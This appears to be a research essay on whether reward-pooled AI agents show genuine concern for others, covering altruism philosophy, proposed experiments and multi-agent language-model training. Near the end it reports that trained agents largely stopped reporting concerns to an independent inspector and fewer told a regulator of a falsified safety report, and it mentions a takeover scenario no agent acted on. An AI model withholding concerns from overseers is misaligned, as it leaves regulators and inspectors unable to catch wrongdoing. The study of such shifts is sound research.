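The +1 would strengthen any of them. A network with random starting weights has none of them at first, but a language model may have learned versions of all three from text. In the door world, A's reward was highest when B had eaten. Training that favours high reward therefore also favours a policy that aims to get B fed, so a pooled reward may instil real concern for others.

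This view, known by the slogan "reward is not the optimization target", is controversial. *when is reward ever the optimization target* includes an argument that it fails even for basic policy-gradient methods because of meta-learning, where training produces a network that itself learns as it acts. If such a network receives its reward as an input, as Wang and colleagues' agents did, it could learn during an episode to do whatever brings reward, which would make reward a target in practice.

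The argument about A holds no matter who is right, because it requires only that a learner without concern for others would also help, as the one-parameter policy does. It does not assume that A pursues reward or that reward cannot produce concern.

How A was trained can be evidence about its motive even when its behaviour adds none. Suppose a researcher thinks shared rewards instil concern for others in 30% of training runs like A's. Before seeing A do anything, she should give concern a probability of 30%. If A then opens the door and every explanation predicts this equally well, she should still give it 30%.

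### Kindness that evolved because it paid

Human kindness has a similar history, since natural selection favoured people who helped their children and probably people who helped others likely to help them in return. If being rewarded for helping during training meant that an agent couldn't care about others, the same reasoning would mean that parents couldn't love their children.

But what a desire is for is separate from why someone has it. People may want water only because ancestors who drank left more descendants. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the desire is still for water, not for spreading genes. The same is true of wanting another person to be well.

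Theorists have described how selection can produce a desire for others to succeed. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* reviews models in which players benefit from one another's efforts and know one another's preferences. A player who values another's success is in effect committed to certain behaviour, and the other player's best response can leave the first better off. Selection for success can then spread this preference. But the advantage can disappear if players cannot tell what others want.

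Sober and Wilson made another evolutionary argument, about parental care. A parent who ultimately wants only pleasure will look after a child reliably only if the parent believes, correctly, that nothing else would bring more pleasure. A parent who simply wants the child to do well needs fewer true beliefs, so Sober and Wilson thought evolution would have favoured this more direct motive.

Applied to A in a simple door world, the argument would support habit over concern. An agent that directly wants B to eat need not work out that B's eating brings reward, but an agent that stands on the switch out of habit has even less to work out. Stich, Doris and Roedder (2010) contend that neither side of the debate about human altruism has made a convincing case from evolution.

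The comparison with people shows that someone shaped by reward can still care about others, which is consistent with the argument about A. But it gives no reason to infer concern from helpful acts alone, even in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of altruism and egoism agree that people often help one another but disagree about why.

Psychologists treat the question in the same way. People who feel more empathy for someone in need help more, but they may want to end either the other person's suffering or their own discomfort. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson, who defends the altruistic explanation, and others therefore designed experiments in which the explanations predicted different behaviour, instead of relying on the extra helping as evidence. Toddlers help people spontaneously from as early as 14 months, so they are unlikely to have learned this from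 rewards and punishments, but an egoist could reply that children are born expecting to benefit from helping.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Training reinforced almost everything a trained agent does. If being rewarded for an act always prevents it from being evidence of concern for others, it may seem that no behaviour could ever be such evidence. This reasoning resembles psychological egoism, the theory that people's ultimate desires are all for their own benefit. Its defenders can find some benefit behind every kind act, even if it is only a clear conscience. Most philosophers reject the theory, so an argument that relied on the same reasoning would be doubtful.

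Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, traces much of the theory's appeal to mistakes in reasoning. One is to start from the truism that people always act on their own desires and conclude that they always act for themselves. Every desire belongs to someone, but whether it is selfish depends on what it aims at. Another mistake is to infer, from the pleasure people feel when they get what they want, that the pleasure was what they wanted. Feinberg borrows William James's comparison with an ocean liner, which burns coal throughout its voyage but does not sail in order to burn coal.

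An egoist concludes that people have only one kind of motive. Claiming that A opens the door only for the reward, because a reward always followed, would repeat the egoist's mistake, since the reward could be a by-product of the action rather than its purpose. The argument about A concludes only that this kind of observation does not reveal A's motive.

Feinberg also repeats a story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all good deeds are selfish when they passed some piglets drowning in mud. He stopped the coach and pulled them out. When asked where the selfishness came in, he said he would otherwise have had no peace of mind all day. Feinberg, following an argument by the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, answers that saving the piglets could bring Lincoln peace of mind only if he already cared about them.

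Sober and Wilson found a gap in Butler's argument. Lincoln's relief shows that he wanted the pigs to be safe, but he might have wanted this only as a means to peace of mind. A's reward does not show even that A wants B to get pellets. Lincoln's relief depended on what he wanted, but the training code adds B's five pellets to A's reward whatever A wants, even if A wants nothing.

The version of egoism closest to agent training comes from the philosopher Michael Slote, who in 1964 considered it as a consequence of behaviourist learning theory. On that theory, people learn to help because helping leads to basic rewards such as food, and they eventually lose the desire to help if those rewards stop. Slote took this as some reason to think that the desire to help had only ever served selfish desires. Psychologists have since largely abandoned the theory, and Slote claimed only that it might be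 true.

In trained agents, the fading is easy to produce. It shows that the learning algorithm follows the reward, but it reveals little about motive. If the experimenter keeps training A but rewards it only for its own pellets, A will become less likely to help. The updates weaken whatever produced the unrewarded help, whether that was habit, pursuit of the team score or concern for B.

The word "reward" can encourage an egoistic interpretation of an agent's behaviour because it suggests something the agent enjoys. Carolyn Morillo defended the view that people ultimately seek pleasure, and based her argument partly on the claim that the brain's reward centre is also its pleasure centre. Later experiments by Kent Berridge and colleagues separated the two by showing that a rat's motivation to get something could change independently of how much the rat liked it. A training reward is even further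 from pleasure, since it is a number used in a calculation, and the agent may never observe it.

Critics also complain that defenders of egoism would let nothing count against it. The argument about A avoids this complaint because help still counts as evidence of concern unless the rival explanations predict it just as well. In the Bayesian example, help without pooling raised the probability of concern from 10% to 64% with two explanations, and to 23% with four.

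Habit is the hardest of these explanations to rule out, because a sceptic could describe any helpful act as a habit carried over from training. To avoid the egoist's error, the sceptic has to say in advance when the habit should and shouldn't appear. For example, if A habitually stands on the switch whenever B is at the door, it should still do so when the room beyond is empty, which an experiment can test.

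### The inference to selfishness

Helping under a shared reward doesn't show that A is selfish either. In the earlier calculation, the observer began by assuming a 90% chance that A was pursuing its own reward and a 10% chance that A was concerned for others. Watching A open the door changed neither number.

Proof that A had no concern for B would not show that A is selfish. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, psychological egoism and psychological altruism cannot both be true but can both be false. Bernard Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate desire is for a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in a cathedral, even after his death. He doesn't want this for his own benefit or anyone else's. An agent that pursues a high pellet total as an end in itself would be similar, and one that acts from habit may have no ultimate desire at all. An agent that pursues its training reward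 is egoistic only if that reward is somehow the agent's own good.

Helping under a shared reward therefore shows neither that A cares about others nor that A is selfish.

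## Which experiments could tell the explanations apart?

Psychologists have tried for decades to separate explanations of helping in people, and Batson's experiments on empathy are the best-known attempt.

### Batson's escape experiments

Batson had to distinguish an altruistic desire to end the other person's suffering from an egoistic desire to end one's own discomfort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how giving people a chance to leave separates the two motives. Leaving ends the discomfort and is easier than helping, but it doesn't help the person in need.

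In an experiment published in 1981, students watched what they thought was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. Elaine was working with the researchers, and the video was a recording. She said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each student whether they would take her place.

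Some students were free to go if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. The researchers also varied empathy, by showing students a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to their own or very different. The proportions who agreed to take the shocks were:

| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| **Free to leave** | 18% | 91% |
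| **Had to keep watching** | 64% | 82% |

Both explanations predict that people who feel little empathy will help less if they can leave, and the students did. The predictions differ only for students who felt high empathy and could leave. If those students had wanted only to end their own discomfort, most should have left, but 91% offered to take the shocks.

Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern with other ways of leaving and another person in need. The exception was an experiment in which they told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". In that experiment, students with high empathy also helped less when they could leave. This is compatible with altruism, because someone can want to help Elaine and want even more to avoid severe pain. Refusing to help when it requires a large sacrifice is therefore weak evidence that a person doesn't care.

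Critics replied that leaving the room might not end the discomfort. Someone who feels strongly for Elaine may expect to keep thinking about her, and would have a selfish reason to help even when free to leave. In 2009, Stocks and colleagues varied how easily people thought they could stop thinking about the other person. Even when people expected this to be easy, empathy still led to more help.

Another egoistic explanation is that people with high empathy help because they fear disapproval. Batson and his colleagues tested this with notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend. Some participants believed that nobody would know if they declined to meet her, and others that both Janet and the experimenter would know. Participants asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered her more time in both cases. But the researchers could not control everything that participants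 expected. According to the encyclopedia, those who believed that an all-knowing God would punish them for refusing could still have had a selfish reason to help.

A different criticism is that empathy makes people feel at one with the person they help, so they are partly helping themselves. In 1997, Cialdini and colleagues measured this feeling by asking participants to choose between pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to say how readily they would use the word "we". According to the encyclopedia, the criticism works only if people think they are literally the same person as someone else, and neither measure shows that.

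Many of these experiments were small, though a 2018 study of 680 people confirmed a link between empathy and helping. Researchers still dispute how to interpret the experiments. Sober and Wilson argued that egoism could still explain Batson's results, and May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, defends Batson against one of the strongest egoistic explanations.

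### Tests for a trained agent

Experimenters can read an agent's reward function and rewrite it, which Batson could not do with his students. But as with the students, a change can reveal an agent's motive only if the agent can detect the change. The tests below use the opening case, where A gives up two pellets to open the door and B gains five. They are meant to distinguish whether A pursues its own reward, pursues the team's pellet total, cares about B, or acts from habit.

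**Retraining with individual rewards.** The experimenter trains a new agent in the same world, rewarding it only for its own pellets. Helping now lowers its reward by two points, so it should learn not to help. If it does, pooling made the first agent helpful. But the result doesn't reveal the first agent's motive, because pooling could have taught it to pursue reward, to care about B or simply to stand on the switch. If the new agent still helps, the experimenter should look for another source, such as reciprocity, selection between groups or, in a language model, something learned before this training.

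**Ending the pooling without further learning.** To study A itself, the experimenter has to keep A's network, and can freeze it by making no more updates. Ending the pooling then leaves the network's inputs unchanged, unless its reward is one of them. With the same inputs, the frozen network chooses the same actions, so A will go on helping whatever its motive.

The test becomes informative if A can tell that the pooling has ended. Suppose a lamp is lit whenever B's pellets count towards A's reward. A has learned to predict its reward from the lamp, but only in episodes where it could not affect B, so this training did not also teach it when to help. The experimenter then freezes the network and turns the lamp off. A should now stop opening the door if it is pursuing its own reward, but continue if it cares about B or wants a high team total.

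An agent that helps from habit should also keep helping after the rewards stop, so persistence is weak evidence of concern. The encyclopedia describes a proposal by Gęsiarz and Crockett that people can keep helping in ways that brought rewards in the past, even when no reward is on offer. A frozen policy is an extreme case because it cannot learn that the rewards have stopped.

**Ending the pooling with further learning.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that egoists could in principle support their theory by showing that desires for other things soon disappear once they no longer benefit the person who has them. In a trained agent, as already explained, unrewarded help fades whatever the motive. It can also persist for a while without any concern behind it. For example, the one-parameter policy from the worked update takes about 130 steps to fall from helping 90% of the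 time to 50% when it is rewarded only for its own pellets.

**Replacing the teammate with an outsider.** The experimenter puts a new agent, C, at the door. C's pellets have never counted towards A's reward, and A has had the chance to learn this by watching C eat in episodes where A could not intervene. An agent that pursues its own reward or its team's total has no reason to help C. An agent that cares about others in general does, although one that cares only about B may not. If A helps out of habit, it should help C more the more C resembles B, so the experimenter should vary C's appearance. A and C should also meet only once, because A could otherwise help in the hope of getting something back, as may have happened between the teams in Radke and colleagues' experiment.

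**Helping at a net loss.** With pooling still on, A has to give up three pellets for B to gain two. Helping lowers both A's reward and the team total, so an agent that pursues either should refuse. An agent that cares about B helps only if B's pellets matter to it more than one and a half times as much as its own. If A refuses, it may still care, like the students who declined the painful shocks. If A helps after noticing the change, the experimenter can rule out both score-based explanations, but not habit.

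One test is to empty the room behind the door. A should then still give up its two pellets if it is acting out of habit, but keep them under each of the other explanations.

One experiment would let agent A raise the team total at B's expense. Pressing a button destroys two of B's pellets and adds three to a store that counts towards the team total but that no agent can eat from. The total rises by one, and so does A's reward if rewards are still pooled. An agent that pursues the team total or its own reward should press the button, while one that cares about B should not. The three pellets go into the store because, if A received them, an agent that cared equally about itself and B could also press the button.

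| Test | Own reward | Team total | Concern for B | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agent trained on its own pellets | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| A frozen, pooling ends unnoticed | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| A frozen, lamp shows that pooling has ended | Stops | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Pooling ends, learning continues | Help fades | Help fades | Help fades | Help fades |
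| Outsider at the door | No help | No help | Helps if the concern extends to outsiders | Helps if the outsider resembles B |
| Help costs three and gives two | No help | No help | Helps if B matters enough more | Helps |
| Nothing behind the door | Stays off the switch | Stays off the switch | Stays off the switch | Stands on the switch |
| Button raises the total and harms B | Presses | Presses | Does not press | No habit to follow |

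All four explanations predict the same result for three of the eight tests, so those tests can't show which explanation is right. The tests can still show how the help arose or how fast it disappears.

No single row separates concern from all three other explanations, so the experimenter needs more than one. The earlier calculation started with probabilities of 10% for concern, 60% for own reward, 10% for the team total and 20% for habit. If A keeps helping after the lamp goes out, the probability of concern rises to about 23%.

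Next, A stays off the switch when the room is empty. Suppose an agent acting from habit would do this 20% of the time and each of the other three 95%. The probability that A acts from concern then rises to 36%. Finally, A leaves the button alone. Suppose an agent that cares would do this 80% of the time, one that acts from habit 90%, and each of the other two 10%. The probability of concern then rises to 61%.

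Habit still has a probability of 29% because an agent without a relevant habit would also leave the button alone. The experimenter could reduce that probability by changing how help works, for example by replacing the switch with a lever that A has used only to get its own food. The calculation also assumes that the results are independent given the explanation. Three tests that all depend on A recognising B by its colour would provide weaker evidence than three that do not.

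An agent may also fail because it doesn't understand the test. If A ignores the outsider, it may not have realised that the switch would feed C. The experimenter can check this by rewarding A for using that knowledge, for example with a pellet whenever C gets through the door.

Batson recognised that people might help in order to uphold a principle, such as the greatest good for the greatest number, which is neither an egoistic nor an altruistic motive in his sense. An agent that pursues the team total is similar. According to the encyclopedia, people may also have ultimate desires to follow the norms of their culture, and defenders of altruism have not begun to rule these out. An agent trained on human text could have learned such norms too, so a table of four explanations is incomplete for such an agent.

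### Testing a built-in social drive

A researcher may want an agent to have a social drive from the start and need to know whether the drive works. The idea comes partly from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from experience, and a steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired and supplies goals and reward signals to the learning subsystem. In this view, a social instinct would be part of what the steering subsystem rewards.

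*Brain-like AGI project aintelope* (2022) responds to Byrnes's call for research on brain-like AI. It sets out a plan to test simple instincts in a single simulated agent, then extend the simulation to groups and show that a few instincts can produce prosocial behaviour. In groups, the researchers would also have to decide whose task payoffs count towards each agent's reward. If they pool the payoffs, agents may behave prosocially with or without these instincts.

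A two-by-two design can separate the two influences. The researcher trains agents with the drive on or off, and with the task reward pooled or individual. Suppose the drive adds 0.6 to A's training reward for every pellet that B eats. Opening the door still costs A two pellets and gives B five, so the drive is worth 3 points to A when it helps. To turn rewards into behaviour, suppose that an agent whose reward changes by x when it helps ends training with a probability of helping of 1/(1 + e^−x). The numbers are only illustrative:

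| | Drive off | Drive on | Effect of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual task reward** | −2 points, helps 12% | +1 point, helps 73% | 61 percentage points |
| **Pooled task reward** | +3 points, helps 95% | +6 points, helps 99.8% | under 5 percentage points |

The drive adds 3 points in both rows. With individual rewards, this turns helping from a loss into a gain, which changes the behaviour. With pooled rewards, helping was already a gain, so the drive changes almost nothing.

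A researcher who ran only the bottom right cell would see an agent with a social drive help nearly every time, and might conclude that the drive caused the helping. If she ran both pooled cells, she might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the drive has no effect. With one observation per training run, she would need about 95 runs in each pooled cell for the difference to reach two standard errors. With individual rewards, she would need roughly four runs in each cell. She could not replace the 95 runs with 95 episodes from one trained agent, because those episodes would all depend on what that one network happened to learn.

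Pooling does not always hide a drive. In Malenfant and Richards's key task, agents rarely learned to help even though the collective bonus made helping worthwhile. A drive that rewarded an agent as soon as its partner picked up the key might make helping easier to learn, because the agent would get an earlier signal. The researcher would need all four cells to detect this effect on learning.

The experiment should also include a sham drive, which pays out as much extra reward as the real one but at times unrelated to B. Extra reward of any kind can change how an agent explores. If agents with the sham drive help as much as agents with the real one, the link to B's eating did not cause the helping.

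Suppose the drive passes these checks and raises helping from 12% to 73% under individual rewards. The researcher can then say that the drive causes agents to help, but not that they care about B, because helping now raises A's training reward through the drive instead of through the pooled pellets. As before, A might be pursuing reward (now from the drive), B's good or the signal that the drive responds to, or it might have learned a habit.

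To adapt the button test to a drive that responds to a sensor registering B eating, the researcher can offer A a way to trigger the sensor while B goes hungry. An agent that pursues the drive's reward should trigger it, while one that cares about B should not. However, an agent that cares about B might still trigger the sensor if it relies on it to know how B is doing.

### Estimating altruism from different groups

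The tests so far change the situation and look for a change in behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis instead watch agents in different groups and use only their actions to work out each agent's intrinsic reward and the weight, λ, it gives to the others.

Changing an agent's partner can help distinguish between explanations for the same behavior. If A stands on the switch while B is at the door, it may give weight to B's pellets, or it may simply value standing on switches. The observer can test this by pairing A with D, which does not value pellets. If A values standing on switches, it will still stand there, but if it did so because B valued pellets, it has no reason to do so for D.

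Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. In n-player games, n + 1 agents are enough if the observer sees each of them in two different groups. The observer can then identify the altruism levels exactly, and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant, if and only if the partners in the two groups change the agent's situation in sufficiently different ways. This works because an observer who has the wrong λ for one agent must compensate by misjudging somebody's intrinsic reward, and a correction that works in one group then gives the wrong prediction in the other.

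The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Agents know one another's intrinsic rewards.
- An agent has the same altruism level towards everyone.
- Its intrinsic reward depends only on the situation and its own action.
- The group is in a kind of equilibrium, where agents choose better actions more often but not always, and none can do better by changing its policy alone.

Villin and Dimitrakakis drop the equilibrium assumption in their preferred practical method. It first estimates which policies the agents likely follow, then favours rewards under which those policies are close to the best response. They also acknowledge that it is hard to check in practice whether two groups differ enough.

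They tested the method on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states. Four agents, with altruism levels drawn evenly from −5 to 5, played in every possible group of three. Another test used a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where two of three chefs worked together at a time. All the chefs were selfish or slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. Each method got the same total number of recordings, and the errors below are scaled so that random guessing would score 1:

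| Method | Altruism error, random games | Altruism error, kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred method, several groups | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Preferred method, one group | 0.352 | 0.076 |
| Earlier method (MAMQL), one group | 0.855 | 0.080 |

Watching several groups instead of one reduced the preferred method's error by a factor of about fifteen in the random games and nine in the kitchen, without any extra recordings. However, another of the paper's methods, which assumes the equilibrium, had an error of only 0.059 from a single group in the three-player games, though it became less reliable with four players.

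Poor estimates of rewards can also do harm. In the kitchen, Villin and Dimitrakakis used the inferred rewards to build an artificial partner with any chosen level of altruism. The partner behaved almost exactly as if it had known the chef's true rewards when it used estimates from several groups. With estimates from the earlier method, making it more "altruistic" did not help the chef and sometimes left the chef worse off, because the partner was promoting the wrong things.

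All the recorded behaviour came from simulated agents whose rewards had the form that the method assumes. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover λ when the agents' rewards contain it, but not how well it would work on people or on networks that learned imperfectly.

If A, B and other agents all trained on the sum of both players' pellets, whoever their partner was, λ is 1 in every pair. Changing partners can show that A responds to its partner's pellets and isn't merely drawn to switches, which is evidence against some kinds of habit. But it cannot distinguish between the other three explanations, because they all fit the same λ.

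Groups that include outsiders would reveal more. If A has λ = 1 towards teammates and 0 towards outsiders, its apparent altruism extends only to agents that share the pooled reward. This would fit both pursuit of reward and concern limited to teammates. A λ well above zero towards outsiders would be harder to explain by reward. The model would first need separate values of λ for teammates and outsiders, because it assumes that each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone.

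### Rewarding an agent for another's options

Another way to avoid pooling rewards is to train a helper without using anyone's task payoff. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* does this by rewarding the helper for how much choice the leader has. The reasoning is that agents with many different goals do better when they can reach many states, so a helper may be useful without knowing what the leader wants.

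The simplest measure of choice counts the states the leader could reach within n steps. The second uses entropy, so that a state the leader is unlikely to reach counts for less. The third covers only the leader's next move. It is two bits if the leader is equally likely to go in any of four directions, and zero if the leader is certain to go in one direction.

In the door experiment, the researchers trained the leader to go for an apple, then froze its policy. When the helper looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future, it learned to open the door. With a short horizon and little weight on the future, it did nothing useful.

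In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader came from a pair that had trained on an equal reward for foraging, while its new helper started from scratch. Over five runs, the helper became about as useful to the leader as one that received the leader's own reward. The leader had both more choice and more success with a cooperative partner, with 55% of the maximum possible choice and 94% of the maximum reward, compared with 19% and 4% when its partner moved at random.

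In a game of tag, three helpers trained to give a leader more choice learned to protect it from its pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers trained on the leader's own reward. The researchers suggest this was because the leader's choice gave the helpers a signal at every step, while its reward changed sharply only when it was caught.

A shared task reward cannot explain the help in the foraging game, because the helper received nothing for apples. But helping raised the helper's training reward, which the researchers had defined as how much choice the leader had. The helper could have learned to pursue that reward, to keep the leader's options open as an end in itself, or to care about the leader, or it could have acquired a habit of helping.

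One of the paper's failure cases closely resembles the test with the harmful button. The leader's apple was at the end of a corridor and the door was open, so the leader needed no help. With a short horizon and a large weight on the future, the helper blocked the entrance, because the corridor was a dead end where the leader would have few options. This preserved the leader's choices but kept it from getting the apple. With a longer horizon, the helper stayed out of the way.

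The blocking helper followed its training reward when that reward conflicted with the leader's success, which counts against the idea that it was trying to get the leader what the leader wanted. But the helper had never learned what that was, so it might also have blocked the corridor if it cared about the leader and believed that dead ends were bad for the leader. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers could teach a helper in other tasks that the leader benefits from apples, then freeze its policy and put it back at the entrance to the corridor.

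## What happens when language models are trained on a collective reward?

Developers also train teams of language models by rewarding what the team achieves. The agents divide up a task, message one another and edit shared files. The reward may depend on a single result at the end.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and reinforcement learning treats each token as an action. The developer has to decide how to credit the team's result to the tokens each agent wrote. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this.

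The simplest collective reward is a shared team reward, which gives every agent the same outcome score. If the team does well, training reinforces everything its agents wrote.

Per-agent credit is meant to reward each agent for what it added to the team's result. One method takes the team's result and subtracts an estimate of the result without that agent. Suppose again that A and B collect two pellets each if A doesn't help B, and that A collects one and B five if A does. Without A, B would collect two. A's credit is then 4 − 2 = 2 if it doesn't help and 6 − 2 = 4 if it does. Helping raises A's credit by two, the same amount it adds to the team's total. Per-agent credit can therefore reward help as strongly as a pooled score does, so it is different from an individual reward.

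Developers can also train only the planner, the agent that splits up the task and assigns the parts. Kimi K2.5's developers did this, freezing the other agents' weights, because training all the agents together was unstable and it was hard to tell how much each one had contributed to the result. The frozen agents cannot learn from the team's reward to help one another, but the planner can learn to give them instructions that make them help.

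| Scheme | Agents whose behaviour training changes | What a helper gets credit for |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome score | All | The team's result |
| Per-agent credit | All | An estimate of what it added to the team's result |
| Planner only | The planner | Nothing, unless the helper is the planner |

### One reward for up to nine agents

Avalon-M1-Mini, a model from the company General Reasoning, is a detailed public example of the first scheme. An agent called the CEO receives a task and can hire up to eight specialists. The agents share files and a message board. They all use the same network weights, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done.

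Sharing weights doesn't by itself pool the reward. If the training code credited each agent's tokens only with that agent's own reward, an act of help that cost the helper something would still make helping less likely in future, even though the agent that benefited was a copy of the same model. Zarov and colleagues do pool the reward, by adding up everything that any agent earned:

organisation's return = sum of all rewards, over all agents and all their tokens

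The algorithm then compares 16 attempts at the same task. If the average return is 0.5 and one organisation gets 0.8, every token its agents wrote receives the same positive adjustment, whether it belongs to a bug fix, an offer of help or a pointless remark. In an organisation that gets 0.3, the same offer of help becomes less likely. Training makes such offers more common only if, over many attempts, organisations that make them tend to get higher returns.

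This is a noisy way to learn, because an episode can last several hours and run to millions of tokens. Zarov and colleagues compensated with large batches, using 200 groups of 16 attempts per update at first and up to 900 groups later. They also set a time limit, so that agents could earn more reward by working in parallel, and subtracted a penalty when the CEO hired fewer specialists than it was allowed.

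Over 200 training steps, the organisations' average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. A single shared score was therefore enough for the model to improve, despite the credit assignment problem. But teamwork accounted for only part of the organisations' advantage over a single agent. On the benchmarks where an organisation with eight hires outperformed a single agent, requiring the single agent to write as many tokens as the whole organisation closed about four fifths of the gap.

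The agents also changed how they divided the work. In 15 environments where they built software, the share of hires in building roles fell by 25.8 percentage points and the share in verification roles rose by 13.5 points. A verifier may spend the whole task checking others' code, much as the agent in the earlier example dropped its own question to check its teammates' answers.

### More offers of help

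Zarov and colleagues also measured how often specialists tried to help one another. Among attempts with at least two specialists, the share in which a specialist planned or offered help to a teammate in its reasoning rose from 10% at the start of training towards 60% near the end.

The later offers were often more specific. In a task about betting on American football, a specialist looked in the shared files for the prediction model, didn't find it, and asked the teammate building it how the work was going and whether the teammate needed help. In another task, a specialist offered to write a first draft of a program or review a teammate's draft.

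The measure counts plans and offers, so it doesn't show how often help followed, whether it was useful, or whether the helper gave anything up. A specialist that has finished its own part may lose nothing by offering to review another agent's, and in that case the offer is not behavioural altruism.

Longer episodes could explain part of the rise. The time limit increased from two hours to just over five during training, and an attempt counted if it contained at least one offer. If specialists made offers at a constant rate, and 10% of two-hour attempts contained one, then about 23% of five-hour attempts would. That is well below 60%, but the mix of tasks was also changing, and a more capable model may be better at noticing where a teammate is stuck.

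The researchers would have to train the same organisations with individual rewards to find out what pooling contributed. Their main comparisons do not include such a run, although their system could support one in some tasks because it attaches rewards to particular actions and so records which agent earned them. They also did not train a matched single-agent model, because they lacked the computing power, but that model would not have shown the effect of pooling, since an agent working alone has no teammate to help.

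Without an individual-reward run for comparison, the experiment cannot show that pooling caused the rise in offers. We would expect a shared reward to have this effect, but agents with individual rewards might also learn to offer help if teammates returned the favour, or if they needed a teammate's part to finish their own. Zarov and colleagues do not claim that every model trained this way would develop the same attitudes.

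### Games outside training

The researchers also tested the model in games it had not been trained on. They ran each game 30 times with each of several saved versions of the model. The earliest reported results are from step 50, so they show how behaviour changed during training but not how the model behaved before it.

In a public goods game, players choose how much of an endowment to put into a common pool that benefits everyone. At step 50, agents gave 49% of their endowment on average. The average rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to 50–53% at steps 186–200.

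The model appeared more generous at step 100 than at step 50 or step 200, and steps 50 and 200 did not differ significantly. Whether training seems to increase or decrease generosity therefore depends on which steps one compares.

The pattern within each game changed more clearly. Agents from every version gave generously in the opening round, but from step 150 onwards they gave less as the game went on. In 71% of those runs, nobody gave anything in the final round, compared with 23% at step 100. When players could punish one another, agents gave 94–97% throughout training.

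The trend was clearest in an eight-player stag hunt. The hunt succeeded only if at least six players chose the stag, while a player who chose the hare was guaranteed four tokens. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

If each agent had independently chosen the stag 56% of the time, groups would have averaged about 0.7 successful hunts in three rounds. They averaged twice as many, so agents in the same group must have tended to make the same choice. Some groups apparently kept hunting together while others gave up.

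The share of agents that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff in their reasoning rose from 84% to 96–100%. After a failed hunt, one agent reasoned that only half the group had chosen the stag and that the hare was the safe choice. Explicitly self-interested language did not increase, so the agents' reasoning does not suggest that they had become greedier.

This result would be surprising if pooled training had simply taught the model to count other players' tokens as its own. An agent that does so should take more risks to make a hunt succeed. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's calculation, sharing rewards halved the confidence a player needed to take that risk. The model might still have come to value others' tokens while trusting the other players less.

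In another game, agents in two teams divided their tokens among several uses. At step 50, they spent 56% of their tokens against the other team. This share fell to about 2% at steps 150–165, then rose to 10–12% at steps 180–200. The agents kept most of the tokens they no longer spent this way and gave some to their own team. They did not become more generous to the other team, as a pool that benefited all eight players never received more than 1% of the tokens.

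In one game, eight crew members were underwater with too little breathing gas, and two had to leave and die for the other six to survive. In all 270 runs up to step 190, enough agents left in time. Too many left early in training, but unnecessary deaths fell from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. This suggests that agents got better at coordinating sacrifices rather than more willing to make them.

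When the crew drew lots, 61% of the chosen agents left at step 50 and 68% at step 200, a difference that was not statistically significant. In two of the 30 runs at step 200, most of the chosen agents declined to leave and nobody took their place, so the gas ran out. One of these agents had written, "Happy to go if the group thinks I should", but the group did not decide and the agent stayed.

Zarov and colleagues think training made the model's cooperation more conditional. It held up when other players could enforce it or when it brought a benefit within the episode, and weakened when it depended on trust. They conclude that training made the model neither simply self-interested nor simply collective-minded.

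This reading fits the public goods game and the stag hunt well. It fits the underwater game less well, because agents gained nothing from leaving but still left in nearly every run. The tokens and lives in these games were also only part of a written scenario and didn't count towards a training reward. A model that plays cautiously may have learned how a sensible player would act in such a scenario, so its choices are weak evidence about its preferences.

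The researchers also looked at how agents treated people outside the organisation. In one scenario, agents could take control away from a human committee, and none of 2,400 did. But agents mostly stopped reporting concerns to an independent inspector. At step 50 they reported at least one concern in every run, and from step 100 onwards they did so in at most 7% of runs.

In a different scenario, engineers almost always refused to sign a falsified safety report. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40% and later recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest the declines may have occurred because training never rewarded agents for reporting to outsiders, but they did not test this. Again, there was no individual-reward run for comparison.

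### Teaching models to share information

A collective reward can also teach agents a skill that they keep using in new tasks. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to share information. In each training task, a team had to choose the option with the highest total rating, but each agent saw only part of the table of ratings, so the agents had to tell one another what they knew and ask for what was missing.

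To make credit assignment easier, Chen and colleagues scored the messages themselves. For each agent, they calculated the probability that someone with its information would assign to the correct option. They then added up how surprising the correct option would be to each agent:

team surprisal = − [ log₂ P₁(correct) + log₂ P₂(correct) + … ]

A message earns a reward for reducing the agents' total surprise at the correct option. Suppose A reports a rating that raises the probability B and C each assign to the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2. Surprise falls by one bit for each of them, so the message earns a reward of two bits. If B and C already know the rating, the message earns nothing.

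When A reports something it already knows, its own knowledge doesn't change, so this part of its reward comes entirely from what its teammates learn. The training code also deducts a small amount for each statement and penalises ratings that the speaker made up. An agent also earns a reward for a request, based on how much a truthful answer would help the team.

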